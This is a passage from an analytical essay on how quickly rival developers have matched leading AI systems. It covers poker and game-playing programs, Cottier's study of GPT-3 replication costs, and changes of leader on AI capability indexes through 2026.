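Libratus had beaten Kim by only 29 mbb, but the standard errors were 69 mbb for ReBeL and 78 mbb for Libratus, so the results are too uncertain to show that ReBeL was stronger.

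The catch-up time in two-player poker was 24 days if the landmark is beating professionals, and three and a half years if it is beating specialists, which Libratus did first and ReBeL matched. ReBeL was not fully independent of Libratus, because Brown worked on both, having moved to Facebook in between. Supremus may have reached the same level at about the same time as ReBeL, but the evidence is a win over another program. That is weaker evidence than a win over people, since one program can beat another by exploiting faults that a person would never find.

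### Pluribus and the price of a poker program

In 2019, Brown and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Tuomas Sandholm moved on to six-player poker with Pluribus. With six players, a Nash equilibrium no longer protects a player, because if each player follows a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form one. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore made beating top professionals their goal.

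Pluribus played in two formats against professionals who had each earned more than $1 million from poker. In the first, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals and won 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both wins were statistically significant, but only narrowly.

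The blueprint strategy for Pluribus took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Brown and colleagues had already used 700 core hours to build a two-player program, Modicum, which narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, a program that had needed about two million core hours. A follower would have to pay for skilled programmers and for professionals to play against, but very little for computing.

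Brown and Sandholm published an outline of Pluribus's algorithms but not its code, because people play poker for money online. Facebook withheld ReBeL's poker code for fear of cheating. Anyone else with a strong program also has a reason to keep it secret, since a player who cheats with one earns more if nobody knows. Other developers sell poker assistance software, and Zarick and colleagues cite two leading products. There are therefore probably more strong poker programs than public matches show.

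Language models were not an easy source of rivals either, at least at first. *SpinGPT* (2025) reported that even leading models could not play poker competently when given only instructions, and attributed this to the shortage of high-quality poker hands in their training data. Models have improved a great deal since, so this finding may no longer hold.

### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player controls one of three races with different units, and gathers resources, builds armies and fights in real time. In January 2019 DeepMind showed its program AlphaStar beating two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Komincz then won a live game against a version with a more restricted view of the map.

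AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then played against other versions of itself. Simple self-play can cycle between strategies in StarCraft, because a new strategy may beat the latest version but lose to an older one. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the league of agents that DeepMind used to address this. The main agents trained against themselves and all the other agents in the league. "Exploiter" agents trained only to find weaknesses, either in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation stage so that they would keep finding different ways to win.

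DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public ladder. By October 2019 it had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

Tencent's TStarBot-X followed 13 months later and used much less computing. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports 57 days of league training and test matches against four players ranked Master or Grandmaster. Against two Grandmasters, the program won matches by 3–0, 4–1 and 4–0. Even if all 12 games had been independent trials against one opponent, 11 wins would be compatible with a true winning rate as low as about 62%. TStarBot-X also played only as Zerg against Zerg, whereas AlphaStar had earned its rank playing every race against whichever opponents it was matched with on the ladder.

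Two other Chinese systems appeared soon afterwards. The company inspir.ai reported in December 2020 that its program SCC had beaten Grandmasters in test matches and professionals at a live event. In 2021 the open-source project OpenDILab released DI-star, including the training code and a trained Zerg agent that the developers rated at Grandmaster level. Players could test DI-star themselves, but DeepMind never released AlphaStar, so neither they nor DI-star's developers could play the two systems against each other.

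Little more than a year after AlphaStar, other StarCraft II systems could beat very strong players. None of them repeated AlphaStar's test across all three races on the public ladder, so the evidence that they fully caught up is incomplete.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, lost two games to professional teams in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It was the first program to beat the champions of a major video game. The teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

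OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%, and 29 teams beat it at least once. OpenAI then retired it from competition. If another developer has since built a Dota 2 program that can beat professional teams, it has attracted far less attention.

The public games also show that a program's results against its first opponents may overstate its strength. In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs as they gained experience against them. They suggest this happened because the training methods did not guarantee a Nash equilibrium and so could leave weaknesses for opponents to find. A rival that arrives years later may face players who have practised against programs, which is a harder test than OpenAI Five faced when it beat OG.

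A follower would have needed far less computing than OpenAI used. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) puts the computing used to adjust OpenAI Five's network at about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) OpenAI changed the program and the game's settings many times during those months. Training a new version, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days. Rerun beat the original in more than 98% of games.

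For comparison, OpenAI used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3 a year later. The Dota figures leave out the many thousands of processors that ran the training games, so the real gap in cost was smaller. Still, any company that could train a model like GPT-3 could probably have afforded a Dota 2 program.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who represent the European powers before the First World War. They make and break alliances through private conversation, and no promise is binding. Meta's Cicero, presented in November 2022, combined a language model that wrote the messages with a separate planning system that predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's.

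Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is a strong result, but it falls well short of showing that Cicero could beat the world's best players.

It is also unclear how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its result. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tried to separate the effects of conversation and strategy in new games against people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) summarises the conclusion as that Cicero won mainly because it planned better. A rival could therefore match Cicero's score without matching its conversation, or the other way round.

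Unlike AlphaStar's followers, later Diplomacy developers could play against the leading system itself, because Meta gave researchers access to Cicero's code and trained networks. Richelieu's developers reported in 2024 that their language-model agent, which improves through self-play, outscored Cicero in games between the programs. DipLLM's developers claimed in 2025 to have beaten Cicero at the version of Diplomacy without messages, using 1.5% as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* went further toward general models, with software that lets any language model play the full game without special training.

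These results make it likely that others matched Cicero's planning within about two and a half years. But games between programs don't repeat Cicero's main test, which was negotiating with dozens of people who didn't know they were talking to a machine.

### Why a rival may be missing

A leading system may have no rival because nobody else could build one, or because nobody had a reason to once the first team had won the publicity and the scientific credit. The second explanation is especially plausible for games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers turned to the no-limit form of two-player hold'em after programmers had essentially solved the simpler limit form in 2015.

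The absence of a rival is stronger evidence that a task is difficult when more people have tried it. Let *q* be the probability that a capable developer makes a serious attempt, and *s* the probability that such an attempt succeeds if the task is within others' reach. The chance of seeing no rival is 1 − *qs* if the task is within others' reach, and 1 if it is not. Seeing no rival therefore multiplies the odds that the task is beyond others' reach by 1/(1 − *qs*).

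Suppose *s* is 0.8 and both explanations seem equally likely at the start. If a serious attempt was almost certain (*q* = 0.9), the absence of a rival raises the probability that nobody could build one from 50% to 78%. If an attempt was unlikely (*q* = 0.05), the probability rises only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of unmatched results would prove little without a record of who had tried to match them.

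The most direct evidence of difficulty would be failed attempts, particularly by teams with as much money and expertise as the leader. But developers seldom publish failures, so there could be several abandoned attempts besides the few that are known. A large standing prize would help, because it would give capable teams a reason to try. If they entered year after year and lost, difficulty would be the better explanation for the gap. If somebody won soon after the prize was announced, the gap was probably due to lack of interest.

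Tencent publishes Honor of Kings, a mobile game that closely resembles Dota 2, and by 2020 it had a program that could beat professional players at it. The company evidently had most of the skills needed to build a Dota 2 rival but chose to use them on its own game. This choice and the low cost of Rerun make a lack of motive the more likely reason why OpenAI Five has no well-known rival. The case is less clear-cut than for Pluribus, where computing cost almost nothing, because a Dota 2 team would still need specialised engineers and many processors to play the games. Dota 2's publisher also keeps changing the game, so a new program could not face quite the same test that OpenAI Five passed in 2019.

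## GPT-3 and the first models to match it

Many developers tried to match GPT-3, whereas it is often unclear whether anyone seriously tried to match the leading game programs. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities recorded which developers matched GPT-3, when, and what it cost them.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and needed about 100 times as much computing to train. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

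Earlier language models usually needed *fine-tuning*, extra training on examples of a particular task. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's text, with no change to its weights. This *in-context learning* let a single model translate, answer questions and do arithmetic with three-digit numbers.

OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings but released neither the weights nor the training software. Customers could use the model only through OpenAI's service. According to Cottier, the team deliberately made the paper dull, and few people noticed it at first. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until mid-July, when early users began posting examples of what it could do, such as writing working computer code.

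### How Cottier chose his cases

In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer trained it to predict text with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. He left out models that use only part of their network at a time. The threshold is an imperfect guide to ability because a developer can waste computing, so he also compared benchmark results where he could.

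Cottier searched a public database of AI models, checked a list of Chinese ones and asked researchers what he had missed. By September 2022 he had found 13 models that met his definition. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3. Two fell short of the definition, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts to reach GPT-3's level. One was PanGu-α, from Huawei and several Chinese institutions, which had more parameters than GPT-3 but learned from only about 40 billion tokens, so its training took about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3's. The other was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, an independent research group whose founders had set out to replicate GPT-3. Cottier warns in his database that the data are incomplete and do not always come from the most reliable sources.

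### Seven months or 23

Cottier's first main date is December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, when DeepMind finished Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 81% of the tasks DeepMind tested. The second date is May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication, when Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Cottier counted OPT-175B as the first successful replication and the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could get.

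DeepMind had a head start on Meta. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier estimates that Meta needed only 78 days to produce the trained model, so most of the 23 months had passed before its project began.

The two figures also have different endpoints. Cottier counts to the date DeepMind finished Gopher, but to the date Meta published OPT-175B. He guesses that OpenAI had finished GPT-3 in October 2019, which allows a third way of measuring the gap.

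| Period | Gopher | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication to the rival's completion | 7 months | 20 months |
| GPT-3's publication to the rival's publication | 19 months | 23 months |
| GPT-3's completion to the rival's completion | 14 months | 27 months |

DeepMind built Gopher 13 months before Meta built its own model, but published it only four months before Meta did. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner.

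Other developers announced models in between, so the catch-up time between public results is neither seven nor 23 months. In May 2021 the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean model with 204 billion parameters. In VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*, Jack Clark, who writes an AI newsletter, said he was waiting for technical details to see whether it was comparable to GPT-3. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) later described a smaller version with 82 billion parameters. Estimates of the computing used for the large version differ by a factor of ten, and Cottier was only 50% confident that it was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

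A better candidate is Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which the Israeli startup AI21 Labs announced in August 2021 and Cottier rates as similar to GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia followed in October with Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and appears to be better than GPT-3. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* lists these models but cautions that the larger ones were not necessarily better than GPT-3. The public catch-up time was therefore probably 14 to 15 months, or 12 if HyperCLOVA was good enough to count as a match.

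### Doubts about OPT-175B

OPT-175B only just met Cottier's standard for a replication. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, which was the largest gap he allowed. Several readers objected that people who used the model found it much worse than GPT-3. In January 2023 Cottier added a note accepting that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. He told one reader that he probably wouldn't class it as a successful replication if he were starting again.

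Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers it approved, so the model was not strictly open-weight either. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible. Two months after OPT-175B, a collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face released BLOOM, which anyone could download, but Cottier came to think that it also fell well short of GPT-3.

If neither model counts, the gap was longer than 23 months. Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022, nearly 30 months after GPT-3's publication, nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The closest was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI. It beat GPT-3 on three published tests, but its developers had chosen which tests to report, and users had to apply for the weights.

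### What it cost to match GPT-3

Despite its weaknesses, OPT-175B is useful evidence about cost, because it is the same size as GPT-3 and Meta trained it with a similar amount of computing. The ranges below are Cottier's 90% intervals.

| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
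| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the saving came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100s, which cost about the same to rent as the V100s OpenAI had used but could be up to six times as efficient.

A skilled team also needs less money. At 2022 rental prices, A100s running at their full theoretical speed could have performed all of GPT-3's training operations for about $0.8 million. Cottier's model of the total budget amounts to

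budget = $0.8 million × *k* × *r* / *u*

Here *k* is the project's total computing divided by the final run's, *r* is the share of the rental price that the team pays, and *u* is the share of the chips' full speed that it achieves. A top company might own its chips (*r* = 0.3), run them at half speed (*u* = 0.5) and use only as much computing on trials as on the final run (*k* = 2), for a total cost of about $1 million. A less experienced team might have *r* = 0.63, *u* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, for a total of about $8.4 million.

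Cottier concluded, in round figures, that in May 2022 only the top three to seven AI companies could have matched GPT-3 on a budget of $2 million. Four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it with $10 million. He was 70% confident that this was broadly right, with the budgets and the skill required off by at most a factor of two.

A discovery at DeepMind soon cut the cost further. In March 2022, its researchers published a formula for a language model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

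loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, for a total loss of 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from training on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would have the same loss but need only a third of the operations. Its second and third terms would be 0.14 and 0.17. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal results on every task, but by late 2022 a developer trying to match GPT-3 no longer needed a model as large.

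### What held rivals back and what helped them

Cottier ranks access to computing as the main obstacle and engineering skill as the second. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81. Engineering skill was a bigger obstacle than salaries suggest, because few people had trained such large models and many of them preferred to work for the leading companies.

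This ranking fits startups and independent groups better than it fits Google or DeepMind, which already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks the two companies were held back mainly by not realising how much a larger model could do. Google finished PaLM, its first model better than GPT-3, about 18 months after OpenAI's paper. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that companies like Google clearly had the resources for such a model even before OpenAI did, but that she didn't know whether building one would have been a priority.

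That helps explain why he ranks publicity first among the things that sped rivals up. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He had no access to either company's plans, so the estimate rests largely on a few interviews and trends in computing, which suggested that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early.

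The second factor was donated computing. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips because it wanted to test them, and French research agencies contributed about €3 million worth of computing to BLOOM.

Open-source tools come third. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of a single A100, so developers have to split the model across many chips and keep them all busy. OpenAI did not release its software for this, but Nvidia released Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BLOOM's developers used. EleutherAI also copied GPT-3's published training settings, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month. He estimates that the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by two weeks.

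Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier. An OpenAI employee said the company delayed it partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards human-level AI. Cottier believes that this delay and DeepMind's longer one both slowed other developers significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

### Why the copy came late

The nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B all came from incremental research. Gopher and PaLM were larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo had a bigger vocabulary, and other developers trained models for Korean or Chinese. A company that can afford to copy GPT-3 can usually get more customers or scientific credit from a model that does something new. But no developer had made the weights of these models widely available, so Meta still had a reason to build OPT-175B as a copy. It wanted researchers to have a model like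 GPT-3 that they could examine directly.

The date of the first replication is a poor measure of when others became able to replicate GPT-3, because several companies had trained comparable or better models before Meta finished its copy. As with Dota 2, a direct copy took so long mostly because nobody had much to gain from making one.

A member of EleutherAI's community commented that the group could have built a full-size equivalent of GPT-3 and chose not to. But Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that EleutherAI had run short of computing power and probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more. After reading a draft of the study, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%.

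The dispute hardly affects the dates. EleutherAI finished its smaller model in January 2022, the same month Meta finished OPT-175B, and a full-size model would have needed over three times as much computing power. The dispute matters more for Cottier's ranking of obstacles, because EleutherAI is one of his main examples of a group that lacked computing power. Black was closer to the decision, and his account fits the group's original aim of replicating GPT-3.

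Another commenter guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after its founding. That would be roughly 13 months after GPT-3's publication, later than Gopher's completion but before any clearly comparable model became public. Nobody has published test results confirming this. Anthropic's founders included people who had made GPT-3, so even if the guess is right, it shows only how fast experienced staff can rebuild their own work at a new company. Outsiders working from the paper would probably have needed longer.

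One reader questioned whether GPT-3 was typical, since other developers had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 much faster and with far fewer resources. Cottier replied that one of those rivals, Stable Diffusion, took about a sixth as much computing to train as GPT-3 and used newer chips, which together made it roughly 36 times cheaper. His figures for GPT-3 therefore shouldn't be applied to cheaper kinds of system.

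### How Cottier's predictions have held up

Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers would publish less about their language models. OpenAI soon did so when it announced GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training method. The developers of all nine models he studied closely had published such details. He was also 65% confident that Google would open fewer of its best language models, and Google has kept the weights of its main Gemini models private.

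Cottier expected models at GPT-3's level to spread faster as costs fell, and within months they did. In February 2023 Meta presented LLaMA, a family of models that included one with 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, close to the size Cottier had calculated. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta intended to share the weights only with approved researchers, but somebody leaked them in early March. Cottier had found no leaks or thefts among his cases, though he had warned that the temptation to steal models would grow.

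He also forecast that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He made no firm plans to keep his database up to date, so it can't show whether that many did.

His prediction that later leading models would be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3 has only partly held up. The leading companies have spent far more on training since then, so most groups can't afford to make a direct copy. But open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of only four months in early 2026. That figure is a lag, so it isn't directly comparable with OPT-175B's 23 months, but it gives no sign that higher costs have left followers further behind.

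## GPT-4 and the changes of leader since

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no rival scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Catching up took 352 days, somewhat less than the 14 to 15 months that rivals probably took to match GPT-3 in public. From the release of Claude 3 Opus to the summer of 2026, no model kept the top score for 100 days.

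### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results. A benchmark is rated hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

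A three-point gain in ECI can look like a big improvement on one benchmark and a small one on another. For example, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 153 should get 83% and 65%.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. For the top models of 2026, the 90% interval extends about three points either way.

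A model built for one field can get a low ECI even if it is the best in that field. Developers can also train their models to do well on familiar benchmarks, or publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of selective publication by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded the paper behind the method, and some of its researchers helped write it. But Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

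It is also unclear how much better a model with a higher score is. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions. Epoch AI considers a ten-point jump equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. On that basis, a model with a three-point lead would handle tasks about one and a half times as long.

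### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 scores 126.2 in Epoch AI's more recent set of scores. The best 2023 model from any other developer, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scores 121.1. Google's PaLM 2, released in May, scores 114.7, and its Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December, scores 116.9. The frontier was advancing slowly before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have improved by about 6 points a year, so Claude Instant's five-point deficit equalled about ten months of progress.

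OpenAI didn't clearly improve on GPT-4 that year either. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the original, and GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, scored about the same as the original. A model stays in the lead for long only if neither its own developer nor a competitor releases a clearly better one, as was the case in 2023.

Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. If a new leader had to be at least three points better, GPT-4 would have led for 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024.

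The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an exceptional model that others needed a long time to match, or that competition may have become much fiercer since. It also says the lead has "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, counting changes between models rather than developers.

### Who held the lead

The table groups the record-setting models by developer, so GPT-4 and the 17 models that followed it at the top make up only ten periods in the lead.

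| Developer | In front from | Days in front | Models that set records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
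| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 53 by 1 August | Claude Fable 5 |

In nine of the 17 changes, one developer overtook another, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. The median model led for about seven weeks. After GPT-4's first year, the median time a developer stayed in the lead was eleven weeks. Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led on 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%.

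Five of OpenAI's records belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer. Removing them wouldn't change which developer led on any date in the table, because OpenAI's ordinary models would have held the same places. Including them could have favoured OpenAI, since Epoch AI lists no score for Grok 4 Heavy, a similar version of a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The most recent change of developer is the least certain. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported the tenure figures in July, when GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. After Epoch AI recalculated the index with more data, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. The July scores also put Claude Opus 4.6 above every earlier model, but OpenAI released the slightly better GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. Counting Opus 4.6 and excluding Fable 5 still gives 17 changes, ten of them between developers.

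Requiring each new leader to beat the last by at least three points gives OpenAI an even longer run in the lead. Eight changes of leader remain, only two of them between developers. Anthropic takes the lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, OpenAI retakes it with o1-mini in September, and no other developer leads before August 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro falls just short of the threshold, having beaten GPT-5 Pro by 2.8 points. This rule is probably too strict, because it can exclude a new model that is more likely than not to be better than the leader.

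By the same scores, another developer took a median of 90 days to match each of the 16 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, with a range of 22 to 216 days. That median is about a quarter of the time GPT-4 stayed unmatched. The median was 78 days for records set in 2024 and 103 days for those set in 2025, so the pace has not obviously quickened.

These catch-up times are not independent, because one release can match several records at once, as Gemini 3 Pro did with four of OpenAI's. The times are also very sensitive to small differences in score. The longest, 216 days, is from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days. In the July version of the index, Grok 4 and o3 were tied.

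### Four flagships in ten days

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later and replaced it after 75 days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra a "generational leap".

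That replacement was one of four major releases between 9 and 18 November. The dates and prices below come from TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that took them from the developers' announcements. The scores come from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). GDPx is a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm.

| Model | Developer | Release | Price per million output tokens | GDPx score |
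|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | $40 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | $10, rising to $20 in December | 10.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | $40 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | $15 | 10.1% |

When SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 12%. Judging by release dates, Fable 5.2 then led for eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it. The dates are not entirely clear-cut, since Google had let people who defend computer systems try Carbon in late October.

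Kan and colleagues describe Astra and Fable as decisively better than everything else. The evidence that those two lead Google's models is stronger than the evidence that Astra leads Fable. If the 206 tasks in GDPx all count equally, Astra did about six more than Fable, which could easily be chance, and about 17 more than Carbon.

### Why the rankings disagree

Neon ranked sixth on GDPx. TecAdmin reports that, by Google's figures, it ranked third on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 61. Both rankings could be accurate because they measure different things.

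GDPx covers eleven fields in which SemiAnalysis expects the most advanced models to be especially valuable, including chip design, quantitative trading and AI research. It deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Kan and colleagues criticise benchmarks that choose their subjects by share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Artificial Analysis does nearly the opposite in its indexes for particular professions, which are separate from its main Intelligence Index. It weights abilities in these indexes by how often real work requires them, using a classification similar to O*NET's, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

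The choice of subjects can change a model's rank even when the method stays the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, each based only on benchmarks from that field. A model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. In early August 2026, five points was about the gap between first place and the best model from a third developer. Similarly, in Anthropic's own results for November, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on one test, AutomationBench, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

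Refusals also affect the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic use safety filters that block some requests about computer security and biology, and a blocked task scores zero on GDPx. Neon had the best biology score, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its competitors refused more often. So they also publish a second ranking that excludes computer security, biology and AI alignment, and gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main ranking marks answers only as right or wrong. They consider both rankings defensible. Someone who wants to use the model needs to know what it will refuse, but refusals are better left out when judging how advanced OpenAI's methods are.

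Arena rates models by blind votes instead of marked tasks. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Epoch AI leaves these ratings out of the ECI because the index's method needs scores between 0 and 1. Models gain votes for being clear and pleasant to use, which marked tests mostly don't measure. But voters may miss subtle mistakes, and if both models can easily handle a request, the vote will depend largely on style.

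Public opinion of the November models shows that users' preferences can differ greatly from test results. Some users on Twitter called Neon the best model in the world, while many disliked GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan and colleagues agree that OpenAI's new models are very unpleasant to work with, but argue that most of these users don't set problems hard enough to reveal the difference in ability. Kan and colleagues made GDPx, so they have an interest in defending its ranking. Their explanation is plausible for the hardest work, but a company choosing a model for routine tasks might reasonably trust the users.

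### How many developers are close to the top

A leader could be called dominant if its nearest competitors were far behind, or if it kept winning by small margins. To test the first meaning, the next table shows each developer's best ECI score on 1 August of each year, using Epoch AI's later set of scores.

| Year | Leader | Up to 3 points behind | 3 to 6 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI (126.2) | none | none |
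| 2024 | Anthropic (130.0) | Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Google | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| 2025 | OpenAI (147.5) | xAI, Google, Alibaba | Anthropic, DeepSeek |
| 2026 | Anthropic (162.5) | OpenAI | Moonshot |

OpenAI was dominant in this sense in 2023, and nobody has been since. But the group within three points of the top shrank from five developers in 2024, including the leader, to two in 2026. Some of those that dropped out may not have slowed down, because the frontier has risen faster since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Three points is now less than three months of progress, compared with six months at the earlier pace. Six months of progress is now seven points. Three developers were that close on 1 August 2026, and Alibaba joined them the next day with Qwen 3.8 Max. Measured in time, the leading group has therefore shrunk only slightly since 2024.

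This can reasonably be called rapid diffusion. Rivals needed almost a year to match GPT-4 but typically about three months to match later records. By 2 August 2026, eight developers had a model within nine points of the leader, and the frontier advances that far in under eight months. The eight included the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as well as xAI, which Musk founded only in 2023. Customers who can wait a few months therefore have many suppliers to choose from, some of which offer open-weight models.

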